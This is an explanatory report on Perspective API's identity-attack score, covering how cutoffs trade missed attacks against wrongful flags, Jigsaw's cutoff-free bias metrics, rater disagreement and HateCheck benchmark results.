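# Identity-attack scores in Perspective API and the choice of cutoff

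## What the identity-attack score measures and how a cutoff turns it into a decision

Perspective API is a free web service that scores short texts for abusive language. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has run it since 2017. Websites use it to help moderate their comment sections, and researchers use it to measure hostility in text such as tweets and chatbot output. A program sends the service a text and a list of properties to score, which Jigsaw calls attributes, and the service returns a number between 0 and 1 for each. The main attribute is toxicity. Others cover insults, threats, profanity, sexually explicit language and hateful comments about who someone is, which Jigsaw calls "identity attack".

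Researchers often use the identity-attack score as a hate-speech detector. They pick a cutoff, say 0.5, and treat every text that scores at or above it as an attack. Jigsaw's definition of an identity attack and the researcher's choice of cutoff both affect whose harmless comments the detector flags and whose abusers it misses.

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces Perspective API to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by Gamergate, an organised harassment campaign in the world of video games. Jigsaw concluded that harassment drives people out of conversations and that human moderators cannot read every comment. It built a tool that leaves the final decision to its clients. A newspaper can warn commenters before they post a nasty message, sort the moderators' queue so that the worst comments come first, or publish low-scoring comments without human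 review.

*Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) names Reddit, The New York Times and El País among Perspective's large clients, and at its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identifies 241 research papers that use or study the service. Of these, 83 tested it as a detector, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 used it to filter the training text of language models, 61 used it to grade such models' output, and 18 were general critiques. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service closes on 31 December 2026.

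### Identity attack, toxicity and hate speech

Jigsaw defines identity attack as "Negative or hateful comments targeting someone because of their identity." Its definition of toxicity is broader, covering any comment that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive others out of the conversation. Researchers commonly define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. Protected groups are those defined by characteristics such as race, religion, gender, disability or sexual orientation.

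A few test sentences from HateCheck and GPT-HateCheck show where these differ. HateCheck is a collection of short sentences for testing hate-speech detectors, and GPT-HateCheck is a later version whose sentences researchers generated with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (Jin, Wanner and Koya, 2024) prints examples from both.

- "I f*cking hate Mondays, man" contains profanity and attacks nobody. Some readers will find it rude, so it may count as toxic, but it is neither hate speech nor an identity attack.
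- "You make me sick" insults one person. It could well drive that person out of a discussion, which makes it toxic, but the speaker's disgust has no stated connection with the person's identity.
- "Artists are parasites to our society" abuses a profession. HateCheck labels it non-hateful because artists are not a protected group.

The sentence about artists is also a problem for Jigsaw's own definition, because many artists would say that being an artist is an identity. The definition doesn't list identities or mention protected characteristics, and its first word, "negative", is weaker than "hateful". Read literally, it covers many comments that a hate-speech researcher would leave out.

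Benchmark labels can also conflict with Jigsaw's definition. GPT-HateCheck classes "All heterosexuals should be eradicated from society" as abuse of a non-protected group and labels it non-hateful, although sexual orientation appears on most lists of protected characteristics. The sentence clearly fits Jigsaw's definition of an identity attack, but the benchmark would count flagging it as an error.

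A sentence can also be hateful without containing an offensive word. HateCheck's template for what it calls implicit derogation puts a group's name before "belong in a zoo", and the result is hateful whichever group is named.

Jigsaw has no fuller guidance that would settle the borderline cases. Hartmann and colleagues complain that it published one-sentence definitions and did not explain how the attributes relate to one another or whether the set is complete. Even for toxicity, the public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while the instructions to the people who labelled the training data accepted either. A model learns from its labels, so the labels determine what a score measures in practice, and outsiders know little about who applied them.

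Jin and colleagues compared the two attributes by scoring the GPT-HateCheck sentences for both toxicity and identity attack and checking the results against the hateful and non-hateful labels. The collection has about 600 to 740 sentences for each of seven groups. The table gives each attribute's accuracy, the share of sentences it classified correctly.

| Group named in the sentences | Toxicity | Identity attack |
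|---|---|---|
| Women | 64.6% | 73.1% |
| Trans people | 77.2% | 89.7% |
| Gay people | 86.4% | 89.5% |
| Black people | 74.8% | 87.9% |
| Disabled people | 69.7% | 70.7% |
| Muslims | 89.2% | 93.6% |
| Immigrants | 55.9% | 68.9% |

Identity attack did better for every group. The gain was about 13 percentage points for Black people and for immigrants, and one point for disabled people. Identity attack still misclassified more than a quarter of the sentences about women, disabled people and immigrants.

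Jin and colleagues also plotted each sentence's two scores against each other and marked the sentences whose scores fell on opposite sides of 0.5. The widest disagreements came from harmless profanity, abuse of individuals and reclaimed slurs, which are slurs that members of the target group use without hostility. These sentences scored high for toxicity and low for identity attack, as expected from the definitions. This pattern is better evidence than the accuracy figures, which depend on the cutoff. A cutoff that suits identity attack may not suit toxicity, so a higher cutoff for toxicity could have narrowed the gap in the table. The test sentences are also short, machine-written and chosen to be near the border between hateful and harmless.

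So a researcher who wants to find hate speech with Perspective has good reason to prefer the identity-attack score, but many did not use it. Hartmann and colleagues describe three practices in the literature. Some studies use the toxicity score to measure toxicity. Others use identity attack as a stand-in for hate speech, usually acknowledging that the match is imperfect. A third group uses the toxicity score to study hate speech or political incivility without mentioning the difference. Such a study can report widespread hate speech where there was only a lot of swearing.

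### What a score of 0.8 means

Suppose a comment gets an identity-attack score of 0.8. There are two easily confused accounts of what that score means.

On one account, the score is the share of readers who would see a comment as having the attribute being scored, such as toxicity. In a question on GitHub, a user quotes an example from Jigsaw's documentation, in which the comment "You are an idiot" might score 0.8 for toxicity, indicating that eight in ten people would see it as toxic. Perspective API's 2022 front page, *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online*, likewise presented the score as the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic. By the same reading, an identity-attack score of 0.8 would mean that eight in ten readers would see an identity attack.

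On the other account, the score expresses the model's confidence. Google's technical description of the service, as revised in November 2019, defines probability scores as indicating the "level of confidence in the attribute label". Hartmann and colleagues, citing a 2017 Jigsaw document, add that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. A score of 0.8 would then mean that, in a collection of comments that is half toxic, about four in five of the comments with that score are toxic. The share would be lower among real comments with the same score, because real comment sections contain far less abuse.

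These accounts can imply different scores for the same comment. An attack in new slang might be obvious to every reader but hardly appear in the training data. Its correct score is close to 1 if the score is the share of readers who would see an attack, but may be 0.6 if the score is the model's confidence. A remark that only half of readers would consider an attack should score 0.5 as a share of readers, however well the model handles such remarks.

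It is not established whether the even-split normalisation applies to identity attack. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, report that Jigsaw calibrated its *toxicity* classifier and did not publish the full method, but they do not mention the other attributes. Their paper and the 2017 document also predate the multilingual model that Jigsaw introduced in 2022. Google's 2019 description defines the probability score the same way for all attributes and does not mention an even split. Anyone who reads an identity-attack score as "confidence under an assumed even split" is therefore applying a claim about toxicity that may not hold for identity attack.

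Google's description lists percentile scores as well as probabilities. Percentile scores place a text relative to a test dataset. Google advises against using them in general because the result depends on the dataset, "which may not match other usecases". The same objection applies to normalising against an artificial half-toxic dataset.

Vidgen and colleagues tested how well the toxicity scores match people's judgements. From 8.93 million tweets directed at candidates in the 2017 British general election, they drew 1,000, taking 50 from each band of 0.05 along the scale so that high and low scores were equally represented. Five trained annotators labelled every tweet without seeing its score, and the majority label was used. Tweets that scored about 0.7 had only about a 0.2 probability of being toxic.

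That large gap is strong evidence against reading the score as a share of readers, at least of these readers. If seven people in ten found such tweets toxic, a majority of five annotators would have said so most of the time. An even-split normalisation would produce a gap in this direction, since most tweets to politicians are not toxic. But the gap may also come from the annotators, who were aged between 18 and 30, had been to university and had spent weeks labelling hateful content. They also disagreed considerably. The strictest found 103 toxic tweets in the sample and the most lenient found 12. A claim about "eight people in ten" is therefore unclear unless we know which people it refers to.

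The study covers an older model, one attribute and one kind of text, so its figures do not transfer to identity attack. For that attribute, Jin and colleagues compared predicted probabilities with the actual frequency of hateful sentences. Perspective's scores fitted better than those of ToxDect-roberta, a detector from academic research, and Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier. Those two models put almost everything near 0 or 1, while Perspective's scores were spread along the scale. This evidence is limited because the other two models fitted badly and a collection of test sentences has a very different mix of hateful and harmless text from a comment section.

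It is safer to use the score as a ranking. Other things being equal, a comment that scores 0.8 is more likely to be an attack than one that scores 0.4, but not necessarily twice as likely. It is also not necessarily a more vicious attack, since neither account makes the score a measure of severity. Nogara and colleagues write that the toxicity score "does not have a meaning in absolute terms".

The score depends only on the text, not on who is speaking, to whom, or what came before. Google's 2019 description lists an optional field for context, such as the article or the comment being replied to, but Hartmann and colleagues describe the scoring as context-free, meaning that the same text receives the same score wherever it appears. A message containing a slur therefore gets the same score whether a friend or a stranger sends it. They also cite a finding that the service scored only the first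 501 characters of an input, a limit that the published documentation omits. If that is right, a long comment that opens politely and turns abusive after that point could receive a low score, and no choice of cutoff would catch it.

### One example, two cutoffs

A newspaper can sort its moderators' queue by score without a cutoff. A cutoff becomes necessary when someone wants a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to delete a comment or count a tweet as hate.

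Suppose a site has 1,000 comments, of which 100 are identity attacks and 900 are harmless. The base rate, which is the share of comments that are attacks, is 10%. With a cutoff of 0.5, the detector catches 80 of the attacks and wrongly flags 90 harmless comments. With a cutoff of 0.8, it catches 50 attacks and wrongly flags 18 harmless comments.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 0.8 |
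|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | attacks flagged ÷ all attacks | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% | 50 ÷ 100 = 50% |
| False negative rate | attacks missed ÷ all attacks | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% | 50 ÷ 100 = 50% |
| False positive rate | harmless comments flagged ÷ all harmless comments | 90 ÷ 900 = 10% | 18 ÷ 900 = 2% |
| Precision | attacks flagged ÷ all comments flagged | 80 ÷ 170 = 47% | 50 ÷ 68 = 74% |
| Accuracy | correct decisions ÷ all comments | 890 ÷ 1,000 = 89% | 932 ÷ 1,000 = 93% |

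Recall and the false negative rate always add up to 100%, because the detector either catches an attack or misses it. Precision and the false positive rate are easier to confuse. Both depend on how many harmless comments the detector flags, but the false positive rate is a share of all harmless comments, while precision is the share of all flagged comments that are attacks. At a cutoff of 0.5, the detector flags only 10% of harmless comments, yet more than half of its flags are wrong (90 out of 170) because harmless comments far outnumber attacks. The false positive rate matters to people who post harmless comments, and precision matters to moderators who have to review the flagged ones.

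Raising the cutoff means fewer errors that hurt harmless commenters and more that hurt the targets of attacks, but it doesn't make the detector better at telling attacks from harmless comments. Going from 0.5 to 0.8 wrongly flags 72 fewer harmless commenters and lets 30 more attacks through to their targets.

Accuracy does not reflect this trade-off. A detector that never flagged anything would be right about all 900 harmless comments and wrong about all 100 attacks, giving it an accuracy of 90%, higher than the 89% of the detector that caught 80 attacks. When attacks are rare, accuracy may be a poor measure of how well a detector protects people.

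To judge the score itself, apart from any cutoff, researchers often use the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that an attack picked at random scores higher than a harmless comment picked at random. A perfect score would have an AUC of 1, and a coin toss gets 0.5. In the example there are 100 × 900 = 90,000 ways to pair an attack with a harmless comment. The counts at the two cutoffs sort all the comments into three bands:

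| Score | Attacks | Harmless comments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or above | 50 | 18 |
| 0.5 to below 0.8 | 30 | 72 |
| Below 0.5 | 20 | 810 |

The attack is in a higher band than the harmless comment in 50 × (72 + 810) + 30 × 810 = 68,400 pairs, or 76% of all pairs. In another 19,260 pairs, both comments are in the same band, and we cannot tell from the counts which scored higher. The AUC must therefore be between 0.76 and about 0.97. If the attack scores higher in half of the same-band pairs, the AUC is 0.87.

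Vidgen and colleagues found a respectable AUC of 0.899 for Perspective's toxicity score on the same sample of tweets in which a score of 0.7 corresponded to a probability of 0.2. Both results can hold because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it. A good AUC is therefore evidence that a useful cutoff may exist, but it doesn't help find that cutoff.

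A score is well calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of attacks, so that 80% of comments scoring 0.8 are attacks. The invented detector is not well calibrated. In its middle band, 30 of 102 comments (29%) are attacks, but at least 50% would be if the score were calibrated. In its top band, 74% are attacks, but at least 80% should be. The detector ranks comments quite well, but its scores overstate the probability of an attack for nearly all the comments it ranks highly.

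### Which cutoff, and who pays for it

*Digital Guardians* (Weber, Huber and colleagues, 2025) reports that Jigsaw's documentation, consulted in 2024, recommended a cutoff between 0.7 and 0.9 for research, adjusted for the application. Vidgen and colleagues had earlier given 0.8 as Perspective's recommendation. They understood that Jigsaw calibrated the toxicity score mainly to keep 0.8 useful for moderation as the company updated the underlying model.

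Cutoffs vary more in practice. Nogara and colleagues put the usual cutoff for toxicity between 0.5 and 0.7, and many studies use 0.5, the midpoint of the scale. Nogara and colleagues also describe a study of YouTube comments after Islamist terror attacks, in which Czymara and colleagues counted a comment as an ethnic insult only if its identity-attack score was above 0.9. The share of comments that met this cutoff was 2.7% for the French comments, 5.4% for the German ones and 6.3% for the British ones. A study with a cutoff of 0.5 would have reported higher figures from the same comments, and a reader who compared the two studies might wrongly conclude that hatred had risen.

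Vidgen and colleagues counted the toxic tweets that one British candidate, Ivan Lewis, received during the 2017 campaign. They found two with a cutoff of 0.8 and ten with a cutoff of 0.7. The choice of cutoff also changed when he appeared to come under attack, which makes it harder to connect abuse with events.

The attraction of 0.5 is that it looks neutral. If a comment is more likely than not to be an attack, call it an attack. But this rule contains a judgement about costs, and a short calculation brings it out. Let *p* be the probability that a comment is an attack, *M* the cost of missing an attack, and *F* the cost of flagging a harmless comment. Leaving the comment alone carries an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Flagging it carries an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Flagging is the better choice when *p* × *M* is the larger of the two, and that happens when

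*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cutoff should be 0.5. If missing an attack is four times as bad as flagging a harmless comment, the cutoff drops to 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2. If the wrongful flag is four times as bad, it rises to 0.8. A researcher who uses 0.5 by default therefore treats the two mistakes as equally bad, probably without having considered whether they are.

The calculation works only if the score is a real probability, which it may not be. If Perspective's toxicity score still behaved as it did on the election tweets, a cutoff of 0.7 would flag comments with only a 0.2 chance of being toxic, and a cutoff of 0.5 would flag comments with an even lower chance. Someone who chose 0.5 because they thought both errors were equally bad would be acting as though missing an attack were more than four times as bad as wrongly flagging a comment.

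The invented site shows the same thing with whole comments. A cutoff of 0.5 produces 20 missed attacks and 90 wrongful flags, or 110 mistakes in all. A cutoff of 0.8 produces 50 missed attacks and 18 wrongful flags, or 68 mistakes. If all mistakes count the same, 0.8 is better, even though counting them the same was supposed to be the argument for 0.5. The lower cutoff avoids 30 missed attacks but adds 72 wrongful flags, so it is better only if a missed attack counts for more than 2.4 wrongful flags.

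Whether a missed attack is worse than 2.4 wrongful flags depends on what happens to a comment after the flag, not on any property of the model. The newspaper moderators whom Weber and colleagues worked with worried mainly about missing hate. They could tolerate false alarms because they reviewed every comment by hand anyway, so a wrongful flag took a moment of a moderator's time. On a site that deletes flagged comments automatically, a wrongful flag harms the commenter, who may never learn why the comment disappeared.

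## How Jigsaw measured bias without choosing a cutoff

Jigsaw doesn't set its clients' cutoffs, which makes it hard to check whether the scores are fair to different groups of people. The obvious check is to count the wrongful flags and missed attacks for each group, but both counts depend on the cutoff. Jigsaw's researchers began working on this problem because of a fault in their early models.

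### High scores for harmless sentences

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that early toxicity models gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high score. Vasserman's Jigsaw slides, *Conversation—AI*, give three more examples. An announcement that a gay and lesbian film festival was opening that day scored 0.82 for toxicity, a remark that being transgender has nothing to do with sexual orientation scored 0.52, and a plain definition of the word "Muslim" scored 0.46. A cutoff of 0.5 would flag the first two of these three, and a cutoff of 0.8 would still flag the festival announcement.

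Dixon and colleagues traced the fault to the training data, 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in 0.5% of all comments. Since about one comment in ten was toxic, roughly six in ten comments containing "gay" must have been toxic, and the model learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

Google adds in its own account of the episode that the labels were correct. It says that most comments containing identity terms (neutral words that name a group) really were toxic, and that the data had too few harmless ones to teach the model that the words were neutral, so more careful labelling would not have helped. But Google overstates the pattern if it is describing the same Wikipedia data. "Black" appeared in 0.7% of toxic comments and 0.6% of all comments, so only about one in nine comments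 containing it was toxic.

As a remedy, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles for the worst-affected terms, enough that texts containing each term were toxic about as often as texts in the data as a whole. They did this separately for texts of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short. They assumed that the Wikipedia passages were harmless, and a check of 1,000 confirmed this for 99.5% of them.

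They then compared the original model with the corrected one, and with a control model that had received 4,620 randomly chosen passages. The test used 77,000 sentences built from templates, half of them harmless ("I am ___") and half toxic ("I hate all ___"), with identity terms in the gaps. For each term, they measured how far its false positive rate was from the overall rate, and added up the differences. The total was 29% lower for the corrected model than for the original, so most of the unevenness between terms remained. The control model's total was slightly higher than the original's. On ordinary comments, the corrected model was about as good as the original, with an AUC of 0.959 against 0.960.

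### Why a good AUC for every group is not enough

Dixon and colleagues needed a cutoff to calculate those false positive rates, so for each model they used the one at which its false positive and false negative rates were equal on ordinary comments. Few clients would choose a cutoff that way. Jigsaw said in late 2021 that most clients set theirs between 0.7 and 0.9, according to VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*.

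Some clients use no cutoff, and the same bias can then hurt different people. If a site deletes high-scoring comments and the model scores comments containing "gay" too high, the site deletes harmless comments from people who use the word. Dixon and colleagues point out that the effect can reverse on a site that reviews every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores. Harmless comments containing "gay" then appear sooner, and other people's comments appear later.

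Jigsaw therefore wanted to test the scores themselves. The AUC needs no cutoff, but comparing its values for the texts about each group fails as a test of bias. Eight invented texts show why.

| Texts about | Scores of harmless texts | Scores of hateful texts |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| Group B | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.7 and 0.9 |

For each group, every hateful text about it scores higher than every harmless one, so both groups have an AUC of 1.0. But a cutoff of 0.5 misses half of the hateful texts about group A and flags half of the harmless texts about group B.

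Moving the cutoff doesn't help, because every cutoff above 0.3 and up to 0.7 produces two mistakes, and the choice only determines which group they affect. At 0.35 the detector catches all the hate but flags both harmless texts about B, while at 0.65 it flags nothing harmless but misses all the hate against A. Cutoffs of 0.35 for A and 0.65 for B would produce no mistakes, but the client would first have to work out which group each comment was about.

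Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, found the same problem in real data from another field. They trained a model on American defendants' records to predict who would not reoffend. A white defendant who did not reoffend had an 81% chance of ranking as safer than a Black defendant who reoffended violently. With the races swapped, the chance was only 60%. The AUCs within each race did not reveal this disadvantage, since the AUC was slightly higher among Black defendants (0.74) than among white ones (0.70).

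### Comparing a group with everyone else

Jigsaw's first cutoff-free measure was the "pinned AUC", which Dixon and colleagues introduced alongside their method for reducing bias. To calculate it for a group, they mixed equal numbers of texts about the group and texts from the whole collection, then took the AUC of the mixture. The pinned AUC falls if harmless texts about the group score as high as toxic texts about other people.

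Two years later, Jigsaw's researchers explained in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) why this measure could mislead. The bias towards high scores shows up in one of the several kinds of pair in the mixture, where a harmless text about the group is paired with a toxic text from elsewhere. If the test data has few harmless texts about the group, it has few such pairs, and the bias looks smaller. When the researchers deleted half of the harmless sentences containing "gay" from their test set, the same model's pinned AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.91. Harmless mentions of frequently attacked groups are scarce in real comments, so the measure is likely to understate bias where bias is most likely.

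Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, solved this by reporting the different kinds of pair separately. They sort texts by the group they mention, whoever wrote them, and compare that group with the rest of the data. Three of their five measures are AUCs:

- The AUC within the group compares its hateful texts with its harmless ones. A low value means that the model cannot tell them apart.
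- The first cross-group AUC compares the group's harmless texts with hateful texts from the rest. A low value means that harmless texts about the group score too high, so many cutoffs will produce wrongful flags.
- The second cross-group AUC compares the group's hateful texts with harmless texts from the rest. A low value means that hate against the group scores too low, so many cutoffs will miss it.

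In the invented example, B is the group and A is the rest. The first cross-group AUC compares A's hateful texts, at 0.4 and 0.6, with B's harmless texts, also at 0.4 and 0.6. The hateful text scores higher in one of the four possible pairs, lower in one and the same in two. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (1 + ½ + ½) ÷ 4 = 0.5, no better than chance. The second cross-group AUC is 1.0, because every hateful text in B scores higher than every harmless text in A. Together, the two AUCs show that B's scores are shifted upwards relative to A's, which the perfect AUCs within each group could not show.

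The other two measures are the "average equality gaps", which compare like with like. For hateful texts, the gap is

*P*(a hateful text about the group outscores a hateful text from the rest) − 0.5.

The gap for harmless texts is defined the same way. Each gap ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. Zero means that neither side tends to score higher, and a positive value means that the group does. In the example both gaps are 0.5, the maximum, because B's texts always score higher than A's texts of the same kind. The name comes from an equivalent calculation, which averages the difference in recall between the group and the rest over all cutoffs.

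The gaps can reveal a shift in scores that the AUCs miss. In one simulation by Borkan and colleagues, all the scores for one group were a little higher than for the rest, but the scores of hateful and harmless texts still hardly overlapped. The three AUCs were 0.99 or higher, while both gaps were 0.42. A client whose cutoff fell between the hateful and harmless scores would notice nothing, but a client with a lower cutoff could flag harmless texts only when they were about that group.

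These measures have a clear advantage for a company whose clients choose their own cutoffs. A client can learn little from the false positive rate at 0.5 about what will happen at 0.8, but a low cross-group AUC is a sign that no single cutoff will work well for every group.

A cutoff can produce unequal results even when the average equality gap is zero. Suppose that hateful texts about one group score 0.55 and 0.95, and those about everyone else score 0.7 and 0.8. The gap is zero because the group's texts score higher in half of the pairs. But a cutoff of 0.6 misses half of the hateful texts about the group and none of the others. Borkan and colleagues leave the choice of a cutoff to future work and acknowledge that good results on their measures do not guarantee equal results at every cutoff, so a client still has to test the one it chooses.

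### What the measures showed about Perspective

Borkan and colleagues compared Perspective's first toxicity model with its sixth version, which Jigsaw had trained on additional harmless text. The table shows some of their results on the template sentences.

| Identity term | AUC within the term, first → sixth | Harmless sentences with the term against other toxic sentences (AUC), first → sixth | Gap for harmless sentences, first → sixth |
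|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.98 → 1.00 | 0.43 → 0.91 | 0.50 → 0.45 |
| gay | 0.98 → 1.00 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.48 → 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.67 → 0.98 | 0.47 → 0.41 |
| straight | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | −0.26 → −0.17 |

An AUC of 0.43 means that a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" usually scored higher than a toxic sentence without the word. The AUC among sentences containing the word was 0.98, so measuring only that would have missed the problem.

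The sixth version was much better at ranking toxic sentences above harmless ones, but the last column hardly changed. A gap of 0.47 for "gay" means a harmless sentence with that word still outscored about 97% of other harmless sentences. The added data made high cutoffs safer for people who write about being gay, but lower ones remained risky.

Template sentences are simple, so Borkan and colleagues also built a test from real comments. They came from Civil Comments, a commenting system used by about 50 English-language news sites. When it shut down in 2017, its archive of about two million comments was made public, and Jigsaw had crowd workers label them. The workers rated each comment's toxicity and answered questions about narrower kinds of abuse, including identity attack. For 450,000 comments, workers also recorded which groups the comment mentioned. This caught phrases such as "same-sex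 marriage" that a list of identity terms would miss. Of the comments that mentioned gay or lesbian people, 28% were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments.

The newer model improved less here. Jigsaw had focused its remedy on comments of under 100 characters. On those comments, bias fell for most groups but not for Black or Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless text. Across comments of all lengths, the two versions differed little.

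In *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022), Jigsaw applied the same three AUCs to its multilingual model, using template sentences in 12 languages. Most values were above 0.7, but for Korean and Japanese words meaning "homosexual", the AUC that compares harmless sentences about the group with other toxic sentences was 0.5 or lower. Jigsaw had found the same fault in English five years earlier.

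Outsiders sometimes concluded too much from Jigsaw's tests. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) notes that the AUCs for English identity terms all lay between 0.96 and 1.0 and concludes that the service was unbiased across groups. That conclusion doesn't follow if the AUCs compare only sentences containing the same term, as the invented texts about groups A and B show.

All these model results concern toxicity. Borkan and colleagues had identity-attack labels but did not use them in their analysis. The identity-attack score might have the same fault, and worse, because nearly every identity attack names or alludes to a group, so a model is even more likely to rely on the name. Researchers outside Jigsaw later tested this by changing only the group named in a sentence.

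### Whose judgement the labels record

The bias measures treat the labels as correct. According to the dataset description from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software project, each label in Civil Comments is the share of workers who applied it to the comment. If four workers in ten see an identity attack, the label is 0.4. The workers judged each comment without seeing the one it replied to.

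Counting errors requires a second cutoff, to turn the share of workers who consider a comment an attack into a yes or no. Analysis code from the Community Data Science Collective, a research group, uses a cutoff of 0.5 for both that share and Perspective's identity-attack score. A comment that four in ten workers consider an attack is therefore labelled as not an attack, and flagging it counts as an error.

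The share also depends on who the workers are. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and other researchers at Google and Jigsaw had three groups of Americans rate the same 25,500 comments from Civil Comments. One group identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and the third, the control group, as neither. Five people from each group rated every comment, using Jigsaw's usual definitions of toxicity and identity attack.

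For identity attack, the control group's odds of seeing an attack were 0.905 times those of the LGBTQ raters and 0.942 times those of the African American raters. These differences are small. If the LGBTQ raters saw an attack in 10% of cases, the control group would see one in about 9.1%. For toxicity, the control group differed significantly only from the LGBTQ raters, and that difference was even smaller.

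The averages are close partly because the groups disagreed in both directions. On about 6% of comments, the average identity-attack rating of the African American or LGBTQ raters differed from the control group's by at least one point on a three-point scale. Some of these differences are due to chance, since two panels of five people from the same group would also disagree on some comments. But 71% of the comments with large disagreements about toxicity mentioned an identity, compared with about half of the comments without such disagreements.

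Four of the five control raters rated "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" as toxic, and none of the LGBTQ raters did. All five LGBTQ raters, but no control raters, rated a comment describing homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour as toxic. A model trained on the control group's labels would learn to flag the first comment and pass the second.

Goyal and colleagues also trained a toxicity model on each group's ratings and tested all three on HateCheck. The model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.75 for the control model and 0.71 for the model trained on African American raters' labels. Perspective's own toxicity model, which had far more training data, had an AUC of 0.66. The choice of raters seems to matter, but it cannot explain the whole difference from Perspective, because the control model also did better than Perspective.

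It is not obvious how Jigsaw should have used these ratings. Vasserman told VentureBeat that Jigsaw could average the groups' ratings or use only a group's own ratings for content about that group. Averaging the control and LGBTQ ratings would label the comment about the frightened family 0.4 and the one about deviation 0.5. The LGBTQ raters were unanimous about both, but the averaged labels are so close that a slightly higher or lower cutoff would put both comments in the same class.

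## HateCheck's comparison with research classifiers at a 50% cutoff

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote the sentences in *HateCheck* and used them to compare Perspective's identity-attack score with three other detectors. Almost nobody disputes the sentences' labels, so it is usually clear whether a detector has made a mistake. This is harder to judge when readers disagree about whether a comment is an attack, as Goyal and colleagues' raters often did.

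HateCheck tested Perspective in December 2020, and the service has changed since. According to Lees and colleagues, the multilingual model that Jigsaw launched a year later was not used for English at first, but Jigsaw planned to move its remaining languages to it. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored a large set of English texts in February 2023 and found that the scores for every attribute had shifted since September 2020. HateCheck's results therefore describe one version of Perspective, and nobody will be able to repeat the test once the service closes.

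### How Röttger and colleagues built the test

To decide what to test, Röttger and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American NGOs that work on online hate. Most of the employees had experienced online hate themselves. One complained that when someone quotes a hateful remark to call out its author, "that will get picked up by the system". The researchers listed 59 things that a detector should be able to do and kept 29. They left out anything that requires knowledge of the conversation and anything people disagree about, such as whether a joke is hateful.

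HateCheck consists of 29 tests. Eighteen contain hateful sentences, including threats, slurs and disguised spellings such as "I haet" followed by the name of a group. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which differs by one word from "I hate immigrants". Most of the sentences come from templates filled in with the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The average sentence is nine words long.

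Ten trained annotators checked the labels, five per sentence. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label for 99.4% of the original 3,901 sentences. Röttger and colleagues removed the remaining 22 sentences and all others from the same templates. That left 3,728 sentences, 2,563 hateful and 1,165 harmless.

### Four detectors and their results

HateCheck requires a yes or no for each sentence, and none of the four detectors came with an agreed way to produce one.

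Röttger and colleagues counted a sentence as hateful if Perspective's identity-attack score for it was at least 50%. This cutoff is well below the 80% that Vidgen, who also worked on HateCheck, had reported as Perspective's recommendation. Röttger and colleagues chose identity attack over toxicity because its definition is close to their own definition of hate speech. *HateBench* (2025), which compares detectors on machine-written hate, uses the attribute for the same reason.

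SiftNinja, a commercial moderation service from the company Two Hat, rates the severity of hate with labels such as "mild" instead of a number. Röttger and colleagues counted text rated "mild" or higher as hateful.

Röttger and colleagues trained the other two detectors, both research classifiers, themselves. Both started from BERT, a language model from Google. One was trained on 24,783 tweets that Davidson and colleagues collected in 2017, and the other on 99,996 tweets that Founta and colleagues collected in 2018. Only 5.8% of the Davidson tweets and 5.0% of the Founta tweets were hateful, so Röttger and colleagues gave each hateful tweet extra weight in training to compensate.

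| Detector | Hateful sentences caught | Hateful sentences missed | Harmless sentences passed | Harmless sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 89.5% | 268 | 48.2% | 603 |
| BERT, Davidson tweets | 75.5% | 627 | 36.0% | 746 |
| BERT, Founta tweets | 65.5% | 884 | 48.5% | 600 |
| SiftNinja | 9.0% | 2,333 | 86.6% | 156 |

The counts are sums of the individual test results. Perspective missed 10.5% of the hateful sentences (its false negative rate) and flagged 51.8% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate).

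Two thirds of the hateful sentences that Perspective missed (179 of 268) had altered spellings, such as numbers in place of letters or spaces between letters. Another 49 used slurs. Perspective missed almost no blunt, correctly spelled sentences and caught every direct threat.

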